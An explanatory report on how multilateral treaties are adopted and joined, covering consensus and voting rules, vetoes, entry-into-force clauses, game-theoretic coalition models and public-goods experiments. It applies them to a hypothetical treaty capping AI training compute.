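# Consensus, Voting and Dissenting States in Treaty Negotiations, with Application to Limits on AI Training Compute

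## How treaties are adopted and whom they bind

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among several states under international law. Before any state can join one, the negotiating states need a rule for adopting its text. Under consensus, a conference adopts a text if no state formally objects. Under unanimity, it adopts a text only if every state votes in favour. Both rules give each state a veto, the power to block the text for everyone. The alternative is a majority vote, usually requiring two-thirds, either from the start or after attempts at consensus have failed.

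Sohn, in *Voting Procedures in United Nations Conferences for the Codification of International Law*, traces the debate over these rules back to the first Geneva Red Cross Conference of 1864. The Hague Peace Conferences of 1899 and 1907 relaxed the unanimity rule to near-unanimity, and the League of Nations moved further towards a two-thirds majority. Since the 1970s, many large conferences have sought consensus where possible. The choice of rule may affect which states join the treaty. A veto can push negotiators to write a text that reluctant states will accept, but it can also let one state weaken or block a text that it never meant to join.

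Governments that wanted a treaty limiting artificial intelligence would face the same choice. Such a treaty could set a compute cap, a limit on the training compute of any one AI model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train the model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute measures work rather than speed, so a thousand chips running for thirty days can reach the same total as two thousand of the same chips running for fifteen.

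Suppose that a hundred states set out to negotiate a cap on AI training compute. State A hosts half of the world's training compute, state B hosts a quarter, and the other 98 share the rest. State A opposes any cap. These figures are invented to illustrate where a dissenting state can block a treaty and where it can only decline to join.

### From mandate to amendment

A's first chance to block a treaty comes before any text exists. Some body has to give the negotiation its mandate, and if that body works by consensus, A can block the negotiation by withholding its agreement. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years, according to *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper published by the UN disarmament office. In the UN General Assembly, members can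 vote, so A alone cannot stop a resolution that convenes a conference, though it can refuse to attend.

The conference then adopts its rules of procedure, and a state that expects to be in the minority has good reason to fight hardest at this stage. Under Article 9 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main codification of the law on making treaties, an international conference adopts a text by two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority decides on a different rule. Consensus is therefore not the default at a conference, and A has a veto only if two-thirds of the states agree to give it one. In standing treaty bodies, adopting the rules can itself require consensus; InforMEA, an online glossary of environmental treaty terms, gives this as an example of a consensus decision. A state that dislikes a voting clause can then block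 it, and the UN climate talks have never agreed on their voting clause.

The next step is adoption, which the United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines as the formal act that settles the form and content of the text. Outside an international conference, Article 9 requires the consent of all the states that took part in drawing up the text. At a conference, the default is a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting. Abstentions normally do not count as votes, so if twenty of the hundred states abstain, 54 of the remaining eighty can adopt the cap, and A needs 26 allies to block it.

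After adoption, A has no more say over the wording and can only decide whether to join. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to its terms, though under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not join. The state then consents to be bound by ratifying. A state that never signed can accede instead, which has the same legal effect as ratification (*NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions*, 2022). A former opponent that joins late would usually do so by accession, so the drafters should provide for it. If they do not, and the negotiating states have not otherwise agreed to allow it, Article 15 requires the agreement of all the parties, so any one of them could keep A out.

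B, which is only half willing, can also join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for B, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation conflicts with the treaty's object and purpose. Under the Convention, if a treaty has few negotiating states and each state's consent depends on all the others applying the whole treaty, every party must accept the reservation. This rule might well apply to a cap negotiated by a handful of computing powers, but probably not to one negotiated by a hundred states.

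The rules on entry into force can restore A's veto. If the treaty has no clause on this, Article 24 requires the consent of every negotiating state, so A could stop the treaty by doing nothing. The United Nations' drafting handbook, *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), notes that this default had never applied to any of the more than 500 treaties deposited with the Secretary-General. Most treaties instead have a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only after certain states, or a certain number of them, have joined. The tobacco control convention needed forty and the statute of the International Criminal Court sixty. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals needed eleven ratifications or equivalent acts, from states or regional organisations that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. The 1996 nuclear test-ban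 treaty needs all 44 of the states it names.

If the compute cap needed only forty ratifications to enter into force, A could not block it, because A cannot prevent forty other states from joining. But a clause requiring ratification by states with 60 per cent of the world's training compute would let A block the treaty alone, because all the other states together have only 50 per cent. So would a clause naming A as a state that must ratify. India voted against the test-ban treaty in the General Assembly and could not stop its adoption, but it can keep the treaty from entering into force because it is one of the 44 states that must ratify it.

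Amending a treaty works in much the same way. If the parties later want a lower cap, the Vienna Convention gives each of them the right to take part in the decision. A party that declines the new cap is not bound by it, and the old cap still applies between that party and the rest. A treaty can create a body that can bind dissenting members, but Meyer (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, calls such cases relatively rare. His examples are the UN Security Council acting under Chapter VII of the Charter and technical adjustments to the Montreal Protocol.

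### The veto and the right not to join

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent, whatever voting rule was used to adopt it. Article 35 requires consent to obligations to be in writing. If 99 states outvote state A and adopt a treaty, A has no duty under it unless it consents. A state that loses its veto over the text can therefore still decline to join. Article 38 adds one qualification, which is that a treaty rule can bind non-parties if it becomes customary international law. Custom rests on the general practice of states and is a slow and uncertain way to hold a reluctant state to a specific FLOP limit.

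Consensus does not secure membership either. Ebo and Prizeman point out that a state may allow a text to be adopted and then decline to join the treaty. Meyer argues that a consensus rule also gives influence over the text to states that have no intention of accepting it. His example is the 2010 conference in Kampala that added the crime of aggression to the statute of the International Criminal Court. Adoption in practice needed consensus, so states that wanted weaker amendments obtained concessions, although Meyer thinks some of them were unlikely to ratify. He is inferring their intentions, which is hard to avoid because a state that plans to stay out has reason not to say so while it is still bargaining.

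Meyer argues that states agree to such a rule because a veto makes bargains across negotiations safer. Suppose a developing country concedes on intellectual property now in return for a promise on farm subsidies later. If the first deal becomes a separate treaty, the country has no formal leverage over the second. In a standing body that needs its agreement, it can block the subsidy text until the others keep their promise. Meyer accepts that the veto may also deadlock the body completely.

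### What counts as an objection

Under unanimity, a state can block a text by abstaining, but under consensus it must object formally and openly. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention gives the standard definition of consensus, "the absence of any formal objection", and the World Trade Organization's rules on disputes add that the objecting member must be present at the meeting. *Unanimity or standing aside?* (Rietig, Peringer and colleagues, 2023), a study of the UN climate talks, cites a 2002 memorandum by the UN's Legal Counsel. On the memorandum's reading, a state can criticise a text and put its own interpretation on the record without breaking consensus, as long as it does not formally object, dispute that consensus exists or call for a vote.

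A state stands aside when it records its disagreement but does not block adoption. It may do so because the issue matters little to it or because it has obtained something elsewhere in return. At Kampala, Japan's delegate set out his country's problems with the aggression amendments just before their adoption, then said that Japan would not stand in the way. Disarmament diplomats speak of "dissociating" from a text. Russia and Belarus dissociated themselves from voluntary guidelines on ammunition, and after lengthy negotiation the working group's report recorded adoption "without a vote" rather than "by consensus". The delegates evidently saw a difference between the two phrases, although the Legal Counsel's memorandum treats them as interchangeable.

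A state should lose fairly little by standing aside in a treaty negotiation, because it can still decline to join the treaty. Rietig and colleagues want chairs to routinely ask objecting states whether they will stand aside. They accept that no such practice can stop a state determined to obstruct.

The chair usually has to judge whether consensus exists, and chairs have judged differently. In 2010 the president of the Cancún climate conference declared consensus over Bolivia's express objection, while in 2013 the president of the Arms Trade Treaty conference ruled that three states' objections prevented it. *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* argues that if one objection does not block a text, someone has to decide how many do, and any fixed number effectively turns consensus into a vote. Without a fixed number, a chair may override a small state but give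 way to the United States, Russia or China. Negotiators might also work less hard to meet an objection they expect to override. The article favors keeping the strict meaning, under which one objection prevents consensus, and adding a vote as a fallback.

### Three ways past a veto

Suppose the cap went to a consensus forum and A formally objects to the finished text. If the rules allow voting as a fallback, the other states can vote in the same forum. The review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have such a rule. Once all efforts at consensus have failed, and after a 48-hour delay, the president may put a matter of substance to the vote. Adoption requires two-thirds of the states present and voting, and that majority must include more than half of all the states taking part. According to Ebo and Prizeman, the conferences have never adopted a decision this way, because most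 states think that an outcome without consensus would be politically weak. There is also no definition of when "all efforts" have failed, which leaves much to the president. Even an unused fallback may affect negotiations. InforMEA suggests, without offering evidence, that voting rules can influence how consensus develops, presumably because a lone objector knows that the others could outvote it.

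If consensus fails and the rules provide no fallback, supporters can take the text to a body that votes. In 1996, after the Conference on Disarmament could not agree on the test-ban treaty, Australia submitted the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia and Russia both insisted that this must not set a precedent. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did the same in 2013. This approach requires an existing text, so it does not help states that could not get a mandate to negotiate one. The text also keeps any concessions that negotiators made while they still hoped for consensus.

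They can start a new forum of willing states, as supporters of a landmine ban did to negotiate their 1997 treaty. This frees them from bargaining with A over the text. But Meyer notes that the organisers must spend time, money and political capital on building the forum, and may have to renegotiate rules that the old one supplied.

### Counting participation

All three routes allow the text to be adopted without A's support, but none makes A a party to the treaty. If the 98 smaller states join the compute cap while A and B stay out, participation is 98 per cent by number of states but 25 per cent by share of the regulated activity. If only A and B join, it is 2 per cent by number and 75 per cent by share. Reporting only one of these figures would be misleading. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a real example of the first case. A UN conference adopted it in 2017 with 122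 states voting in favour, and no nuclear-weapon state took part in the negotiations.

Which figure matters more depends on the treaty's purpose. Ebo and Prizeman think that flexible voting rules could plausibly win broad endorsement for some humanitarian norms, whereas measures on the possession of nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them. A compute cap looks more like the nuclear measures, since its effect depends on the states where the large training runs take place. The number of parties also matters, because a developer facing a cap in one country could try to train its model in another.

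Shares also change over time, so drafters who use them have to choose a date for measuring them. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, required 55 parties to enter into force, including industrialised states responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A compute cap would also need a base year. If new data centres were built mainly outside A, a clause based on an old year would leave A with a blocking share even after its share of the world's training compute had fallen below half.

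## What formal models predict when vetoes are removed

The power to block a treaty's text and the decision to join the treaty are legally separate, but one can affect the other. Political scientists and economists have studied this link with formal models, in which they make assumptions about what states want and work out how those states would behave. The models differ mainly in the choices they give states. In some, states bargain over a text. In others, they choose whether to carry out a decision they voted against, or whether to stay out of the treaty and still benefit from what its members provide.

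### The least willing state and the level of a treaty

The political scientist Arild Underdal proposed the "law of the least ambitious program" in 1980, in a book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. Under this law, if every significant party has to agree to a measure, and each judges the measure only on its merits, without side deals, collective action will go no further than the least enthusiastic party accepts. If nine fishing states would cut their catch by 30 per cent and a tenth state would cut by only 5 per cent, they will agree on 5 per cent. Underdal assumed that states weigh consequences rationally and care only about their own payoffs, though he accepted that arguments, payments or pressure can shift a reluctant state.

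In 1998 he narrowed the claim to "pivotal" parties, those that an agreement cannot do without. Hovi and Sprinz (2006) point out in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol entered into force even though the United States had repudiated it.

The law implies that if the least willing state loses its veto, the others can adopt a more ambitious text. It does not predict whether that state will then join. Hovi and Sprinz also find four limits on its predictions about the text.

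Some bodies decide by majority vote, so no single state has a veto. In the late 1980s, European governments were deadlocked over catalytic converters for small cars while they needed unanimity. They agreed on an ambitious standard once majority voting applied, although other factors helped. Unanimity did not always produce deadlock. When the same governments negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants, Britain was the least ambitious. The others compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone, and it then made concessions.

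Underdal also assumed that if talks fail, each state goes its own way. Often an existing arrangement continues instead, and states that prefer it can veto any change. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have prevented the sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Once they were imposed, lifting them took nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member could keep them in place. The convention on trade in endangered species requires a two-thirds majority both to ban trade in a species and to lift the ban, so just over a third of the votes can preserve a ban.

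For the same reason, unanimity can defeat the least ambitious proposal. In 1996–97 Britain led an attempt to limit the effects of European Court of Justice rulings, but it could not get the unanimous support the change needed, and the court kept its powers. Even when every state wants weaker rules than the existing ones, the most ambitious state can get the rules it prefers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a treaty requires a 10 per cent cut in emissions and its three members would now prefer 8, 5 and 3 per cent. The member that prefers 8 would rather keep 10 than accept 5 or 3, so it vetoes both. The other two prefer 8 to 10, so the likely result is 8.

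The fourth limit is that the outcome can depend on the order of voting. Suppose one state wants a strict reform and another wants a mild one, but both prefer either version to no reform. If they vote on the strict version first, the state that wants the mild one will veto it, knowing that the other will then accept the mild version rather than nothing. If they vote on the mild version first, the state that wants the strict one will veto it for the same reason, and the strict version will pass.

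In a negotiation for a new treaty there is usually no rule in place, so a veto favours the states that want the weakest limits. Once the treaty exists, a veto over amendments lets a state block changes that would weaken or strengthen it. Supporters of a strict treaty would therefore do best with a vote on its adoption and unanimity for any later relaxation, while its opponents have reason to want the reverse.

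### When an outvoted state complies

Underdal's law is about what states will agree to. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, examine what happens after a vote, when the losing side is supposed to carry out a decision it opposed and no outside authority can force it to.

In the model, a group of N states considers a series of proposals for collective action. An action works only if every state takes part. One example is a customs union raising its common tariff, where a single member that doesn't raise its tariff may undo the effect for all. When every state acts, each receives a benefit B. Each state's cost of acting is either low (L, less than B) or high (H, more than B), and only the state itself knows which. The states first vote and then decide separately whether to act. A state that acts bears its cost even if another state's refusal makes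 the action fail.

If this happens only once, the states can do no better than they would under a unanimity rule. A high-cost state would lose by acting and nobody can compel it, so the action succeeds only when every state wants it.

A court that could enforce votes would make a better rule possible. The states choose their voting rule before they know which side of future questions they will be on, so they want the rule with the highest total payoff. Each yes vote represents a gain of B − L and each no vote a loss of H − B. The efficient quota, q*, is the smallest number of yes votes at which the gains cover the losses:

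q* = N × (H − B) / (H − L), rounded up to a whole number.

With ten states, a benefit of 1 and costs of 0.5 or 2, the formula gives 6.67, so seven yes votes should be enough. Seven states then gain 0.5 each and three lose 1 each, for a net gain of 0.5.

Without a court, those three have to comply voluntarily. By refusing, an outvoted state saves H − B now but gives up the benefits of future cooperation. Maggi and Morelli write this as a condition:

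H − B ≤ U × δ / (1 − δ).

U is the payoff a state expects per round under the quota. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. If the condition holds, the efficient quota is self-enforcing. If it fails, the best rule is unanimity. A compromise quota, such as nine out of ten, does not help in this model, because an outvoted state saves just as much by refusing to comply and has less future cooperation to lose.

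Maggi and Morelli illustrate the efficient quota with two states, a benefit of 1 and costs of 0.5 or 1.2. When the states disagree, acting gives one of them 0.5 and costs the other 0.2, a joint gain of 0.3. So q* is 1, and one yes should be enough. (With two states, that is only half the votes. For larger groups they consider only quotas above half, since with a smaller one two rival groups could keep reversing each other's decisions.)

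The arithmetic from here on is this report's own and assumes that each cost is equally likely and that the two states' costs are independent. Under unanimity, the states act only when both costs are low, which happens in a quarter of the rounds, so each state's expected payoff is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 per round. If one yes is enough, they also act when they disagree. Each state then wins a disputed vote in a quarter of the rounds, gaining 0.5, and loses one in another quarter, losing 0.2. Its expected payoff rises to 0.125 + 0.125 − 0.05 = 0.2.

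An outvoted state saves 0.2 by refusing to act. Maggi and Morelli assume that a refusal ends all cooperation for good, so the state would lose 0.2 in every later round and complies if its discount factor is at least 0.5. If a refusal only brings back unanimity, the state loses 0.075 a round (0.2 minus 0.125) and complies only if its discount factor is at least about 0.73. Real organisations seem more likely to fall back on unanimity than to stop cooperating forever, so the higher threshold is probably more realistic.

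The discount factor is higher when governments are patient and stable and when the organisation makes decisions often. Maggi and Morelli therefore expect majority voting in busy organisations with stable members. They also predict that growing organisations may move from unanimity to majority voting but will not move back, and they cite the European Union and the International Standards Organization as examples. A treaty conference that meets once is much less favourable to majority voting, because an outvoted state has little future cooperation to lose unless the members deal with each other regularly elsewhere.

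Similar preferences also favour majority voting. Maggi and Morelli argue that states that usually agree gain more from cooperating and so have more to lose by defecting. But the result appears to depend on how harsh the punishment is. If the two states in the example had the same cost in 80 per cent of rounds instead of 50, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to about 0.47 when a refusal ends all cooperation. When a refusal only brings back unanimity, the threshold would rise from 0.73 to about 0.87, because states that nearly always agree do almost as well under unanimity.

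Majority voting is harder to sustain when stakes are high, because a strongly opposed state avoids a larger loss by refusing to comply. When discount factors (the weight states give to future payoffs) are in a middle range, the best arrangement is unanimity on sensitive questions and majority voting on technical ones. The European Union does something like this, keeping unanimity for foreign policy and the admission of new members.

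Side payments make it easier to get an outvoted state to comply. In the two-state example, a payment of 0.1 from the winner to the loser halves what the loser saves by refusing and lowers the threshold discount factor from 0.5 to about 0.33. The winner has to pay after the loser acts, because a state that has already been paid is as tempted to refuse as before. But nobody can enforce the payment either, and a state that favours the action may vote no in the hope of being paid. If the discount factor is low enough, unanimity remains the best rule even with side payments.

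The assumption that matters most for treaties is that no state knows which side it will be on next time. This is reasonable for a standing organisation with a varied agenda, but much less so for a negotiation about one activity, where everyone knows who is opposed. If one of the two states always had the high cost, it would never gain from a rule under which one yes vote is enough, and it would refuse to act from the start. Maggi and Morelli do not solve cases with such lasting differences, but they expect the best rule to give a veto to powerful states, which have less to lose if cooperation collapses. Caro-Burnett (2020), in *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, extends the model to unequal states and finds that the best rule is equivalent to giving them different voting weights. Under some conditions, this rule concentrates power in a small council that resembles the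 UN Security Council.

Unanimity may be the better rule even in some organisations where a majority can impose its decision. *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions* (Macé and Treibich, 2023) gives an example with three members. Some proposals give the members payoffs of 5, 1 and −3, and the others give 5, −1 and −1. All produce a net gain, so the members do best over time by passing everything, even though some must then vote against their immediate interests. If this cooperation broke down, no proposal would pass under unanimity, but those with two winners would still pass under majority voting. Members therefore lose less from a breakdown under majority voting and have less reason to keep cooperating. If more than two-thirds of the proposals have two winners, then for some discount factors only unanimity gets everything passed.

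### Who joins and who free-rides

In Maggi and Morelli's basic model, no state gains anything if one of them refuses to act. Many environmental treaties are different, because a state that stays out still benefits from the cleaner air or more stable climate that the members' efforts produce. It can therefore support a treaty's aims and still prefer to leave the work to others.

In 1993, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco modelled how many states would join such a treaty, as did *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994). In this literature, a group of members is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus 2008) describes the standard version, which has a single treaty that any state may join. The members then choose the policy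 that maximises their combined payoff, and all of them comply. Each outsider acts in its own interest.

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026), a literature review, reports that early papers typically found stable groups of only two or three states. Later work on a common version of the model found a maximum of four, however many states there were in total. Barrett concluded that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

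A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows why. Each of ten states can give up 1 unit of benefit to contribute to a common good, and each contribution gives every state 0.3 units, whether or not that state contributes. No state will contribute alone, because it would give up 1 and get back 0.3. If all ten contribute, each gives up 1 and receives 3, for a net gain of 2. A group of members gains from contributing only if it has at least four states, since three contributions give each state 0.9, less than the 1 it gave up.

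| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | none outside | 2.7 |

An agreement with four members is stable. If one left, the other three would stop contributing and the leaver would get nothing. An outsider's payoff would fall from 1.2 to 0.5 if it joined, so the other six stay out and free-ride. In any larger group, each member does better by leaving. The ten states' payoffs total 8, compared with 20 if they had all joined.

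None of this depends on how the states adopted the text. The six outsiders stay out because they can get most of the treaty's benefits without taking on its obligations, not because they oppose it, so removing a veto would not make them join.

A minimum participation clause can change that. Suppose that the treaty takes effect only if all ten states join. A state that stays out no longer gets 2.7, because without it there is no treaty and everyone gets nothing. If the other nine have joined, the tenth does best by joining too, so full membership is an equilibrium, meaning that no state can gain by changing its own decision. There are other equilibria, because if several states stay out, none of them can bring the treaty into force alone, so none gains by joining. But joining is not risky, because the treaty binds no one until all ten have joined.

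The other states might not keep to the clause. If nine states have joined and the tenth refuses, the nine would each get 1.7 by going ahead without the tenth and nothing by insisting on the clause. A state that expects them to give in will stay out to get 2.7. The clause therefore works only if the members can convince everyone that they would rather have no treaty than waive it.

A clause that requires every state to join also gives a veto to any state that really is opposed. Suppose the tenth state would have to give up 4 to contribute, instead of 1. Even with full membership it would end up 1 worse off, so it refuses, and under a clause requiring all ten, the others get nothing. If the clause requires nine, the remaining states can each get 1.7, and the treaty collapses if any of them leaves. Negotiators would want to set the threshold at the number of states that stand to gain. They cannot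 observe that number directly, and a state that hopes to free-ride has a reason to pretend it is opposed.

The clause makes explicit what one branch of the literature assumes, that the whole agreement would collapse if any member left. In those models, all states join to prevent this. Grabisch and colleagues attribute the contrast between very small groups and full membership to different assumptions about the reaction to a departure. Finus doubts that the collapse models can explain the actual failures of environmental cooperation, because the punishment they assume is so severe. In some other models, states look further ahead and consider whether their own departure would lead others to leave, and groups of other sizes can then be stable.

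Members can also penalize states that stay out. In the ten-state example, once a treaty is under way, a state that joins contributes 1 and gets back 0.3 of it, so a trade penalty greater than 0.7 would lead every outsider to join. The penalty would also hurt the members' own trade. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may not be credible or legitimate. Grabisch and colleagues find that a charge for leaving can also produce a larger stable group, though it only affects states that have already joined.

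Some of these models include voting, but as a way to decide who may join. *The effect of membership rules and voting schemes* (Finus, Altamirano-Cabrera and van Ierland, 2005) used a climate model of twelve world regions to compare open membership with rules that let existing members vote on applicants. Restricted membership produced better welfare and environmental results than open membership, and admission by unanimous vote produced better results than admission by majority. This is evidence for a veto over new members, but it does not show that a conference should need unanimity to adopt its text. Restricting admission may help because a newcomer can destabilize a stable group under open membership. Such a rule is less useful for a treaty meant to include every large emitter.

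### Whether depth costs participation

If removing a veto allows a more demanding text, fewer states may be willing to join. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1998) argues that states can cooperate more deeply by starting with a small group of the most willing and admitting others over time. A treaty that includes everyone from the start has to accommodate reluctant states. Hovi and Sprinz's point about existing rules supports this strategy, because if the founders set a high standard and keep a veto over changes, later members cannot easily lower it.

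In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan replied that the trade-off comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. If a treaty can set different obligations for different states, a reluctant state can join with a modest commitment without weakening anyone else's.

A small calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose there are ten states of equal size, with no free-riding. The first is willing to cut emissions by at most 1 per cent, the second by 2, and so on up to 10. If every member must make the same cut, all ten states join a treaty that requires 1 per cent, and their cuts add up to 10 percentage points. Only six join a treaty that requires 5 per cent, but their cuts add up to 30. One joins a treaty that requires 10 per cent, so the total is again 10. If each state instead commits to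 its own maximum, all ten join and the total is 55.

Both positions can be right about different treaties. With a uniform obligation, requiring consensus among all ten states would produce the 1 per cent treaty, while a vote could produce a better one with four fewer parties. With separate obligations, there is no trade-off between a better treaty and more parties.

Gilligan's solution requires negotiators to find out what each state would accept. A state willing to cut by 8 per cent may claim it can manage only 3, and a treaty that lets each state choose its own commitment gives it little reason to admit more. Differentiation can also bring in states that add very little. Grabisch and colleagues describe a model with unequal countries in which large groups are stable only if they include members that contribute little to the common good, so the treaty has many parties but emissions barely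 fall.

States can also let members opt out of particular decisions. *United We Vote* (Eguia 2006) studies this option in a different setting, where a group of states agrees to cast all its votes together in a larger body such as the UN General Assembly. Simple majority voting inside the group gives the highest total benefit but may leave some members worse off. A supermajority rule can leave every member better off in more cases, and an opt-out sometimes does so when no supermajority rule would. Even then, some members may prefer to leave and let the others cooperate without them.

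A treaty with different limits for different countries would fail if the regulated activity could move to the country with the most lenient limit. In that case, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's assumption that all parties adopt the same policy is closer to the truth, and stricter limits may well mean fewer parties.

### Goods that one outsider can undo

The right model depends on how a state that stays out affects the members. In some cases it does them little harm and gets no benefit from their action. Maggi and Morelli cover this in an extension to their model, where the action can succeed without everyone and only those who take part benefit. When the discount factor is low, meaning that states give little weight to future payoffs, it is best for the willing states to go ahead if there are enough of them. Their example is Britain's decision not to adopt the euro. In such cases a veto for the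 unwilling state would only obstruct the others, and removing it harms no one.

The stable-coalition model fits better when a state outside the treaty shares the benefits without destroying them, as with most pollution. In that case the main danger is free-riding, which a minimum participation clause or a penalty can help reduce.

Maggi and Morelli's basic model, without its assumption that states do not know which side they will be on, is the closest match for cases where a single outsider can undo the whole benefit. Voting then achieves much less than it appears to, because the majority can adopt the text but the dissenting state still determines whether the treaty works. In Underdal's terms, that state is pivotal under any rules of procedure. The other states have no reason to free-ride, because the treaty yields no benefit if any of them stays out. Supporters give up very little by including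 a clause that requires every indispensable state to participate, since the treaty would be useless without those states, and the clause spares supporters the burdens of a treaty that fails. Maggi and Morelli suggest expelling a state that defects as a more credible punishment than ending all cooperation, but expulsion would not work here because the remaining members could achieve nothing without that state.

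To bring the dissenting state in, the others would have to weaken the treaty until that state gains from joining, pay it, or offer it something it wants in another negotiation. A penalty for staying out could also work if imposing it doesn't hurt the others too much. A consensus rule at least forces them to discuss these options before they finish the text, though it also gives a veto to states whose participation does not matter.

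In most real cases, including a compute cap, an outsider may undo only part of the benefit. In the ten-state example, nine members each receive 2.7 and give up 1. If the tenth state's activities cancelled half of the 2.7, each member would still gain 0.35, and the nine could reasonably proceed without that state. If its activities cancelled more than about 63 per cent, the nine would lose by going ahead, and only a treaty that included the tenth state would be worth having.

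## What laboratory experiments found

A model's predictions depend on its assumptions about motives. In a laboratory experiment, real people face a similar choice for money, and researchers can change the voting rule while keeping everything else the same. Most of these experiments use a public goods game, which has the same temptation to free-ride as the ten-state example. Each player receives points that convert to cash and decides how many to put into a common pot, which pays out to everyone.

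To make the game resemble a treaty, researchers let players choose whether to join a coalition. Members then vote on how much each must contribute, under a rule the researchers set, and the software collects that amount. Players who don't join contribute what they like and still benefit from the pot.

In an experiment at Waseda University in Tokyo, each of ten players had 20 points, and each point put into a shared pot gave every player 0.4 points. If nobody contributed, each player kept 20. If three players formed a coalition and put in all their points, each member ended with about 23 points and each outsider with 44. A fourth player who joined them would have ended with about 32 instead of 44. If all ten had joined, each would have ended with almost 80.

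### Removing the veto inside a coalition

Dannenberg (2012), in *Coalition Formation and Voting in Public Goods Games*, compared three rules for setting members' contributions: unanimity, a qualified majority and a simple majority. Coalitions were relatively large under unanimity, and their members contributed moderate amounts. Under majority voting, few players joined, but those who did contributed a lot. The players' total payoff did not differ significantly between the rules. Dannenberg had noted in a 2010 working paper, *Voting in International Environmental Agreements*, that most earlier experiments told members to contribute the ideal amount, so they could not show how bargaining affected the decision to join.

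Groups with equal welfare can divide contributions very differently. The pot receives the same amount when eight members each give half their points as when four give all of theirs and the others give none.

The Waseda experiment, which had 270 participants, tested the same change in larger groups. Members could vote to dissolve the coalition, to make everyone give half their points, or to make everyone give all of them. Under the plurality rule, the option with the most votes won, and members had to contribute even if they had voted against it. Under unanimity, a single vote to dissolve prevented any agreement. Some groups did not have the half-contribution option. Each group played 20 rounds together.

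Removing the veto made people less willing to join. The average coalition had three or four members under plurality voting and at least five under unanimity. With all three options, 15 per cent of players joined in every round under unanimity, compared with 4 per cent under plurality. But the larger coalitions often failed to take effect. With three options, only 10 per cent of the coalitions that started under unanimity took effect, compared with roughly 62 per cent under plurality. Unanimity did better when members had only two options, and experienced players then did about as well under it as under plurality. Across all the games, the two effects cancelled out, and the voting rule made no significant difference to average contributions or welfare.

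Under unanimity, people risk very little by joining a coalition, because any member can block an outcome they dislike. A large coalition may therefore include many people who have not really committed to anything. Under plurality, those who join are mostly willing to contribute.

A third experiment suggests that weaker demands alone may not attract members. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010), players accepted a coalition more readily when its members could negotiate the terms. Each member suggested a minimum contribution, and the lowest suggestion applied to them all. When the researchers instead prescribed a lower contribution in advance, no additional players joined. Players seem to have joined because they had control over the terms, which a veto also gives. A conference that weakens its text without giving reluctant states a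 say in it might gain few parties.

### Groups that nobody can leave

If players cannot stay out, a voting rule can affect only what the group does. Sauermann and Glassmann (2014), in *Restraining free-riders*, studied this case with 344 students in Cologne. Four teams of three shared a pot, and each team decided how many of its 20 points to contribute. Every team received half a point for each point in the pot. In 12 sets of four teams, each team decided by majority, and in another 12 each team had to be unanimous. The other 56 students played as individuals. The game lasted 15 rounds.

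Teams that decided by majority contributed 12.79 points on average, close to the individuals' 13.19, while teams that needed unanimity contributed 10.41. The evidence that the voting rule made a difference is weak, because a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 13 per cent of the time if the rule had no effect. Leaving out the last three rounds, when contributions collapsed everywhere, reduces that figure to 9 per cent.

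The votes inside the teams help to explain the gap. Under majority voting, only the middle member's first vote had a significant influence on the team's decision. Under unanimity, the least generous member also had a clear influence, and more than the most generous member. The rules let a generous member hold out as long as a selfish one, but Sauermann and Glassmann suggest, drawing on personality research, that uncooperative people are more stubborn. Their teams had to keep voting until they agreed, so nobody could win by preventing a decision. In a treaty negotiation, the least willing state often can win that way, so unanimity may lower contributions more than it did in Cologne.

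The Waseda researchers also ran a version in which all ten players had to belong to the coalition. With plurality voting, the coalition almost always took effect. But about a fifth of the votes were for dissolving it, and some players kept voting that way, so they could have blocked it every time under a unanimity rule. Dannenberg and colleagues found that groups often came close to the best possible contribution when everyone had to take part in the bargaining. Since states can decline to join, these results probably overstate what a voting rule could achieve in a treaty.

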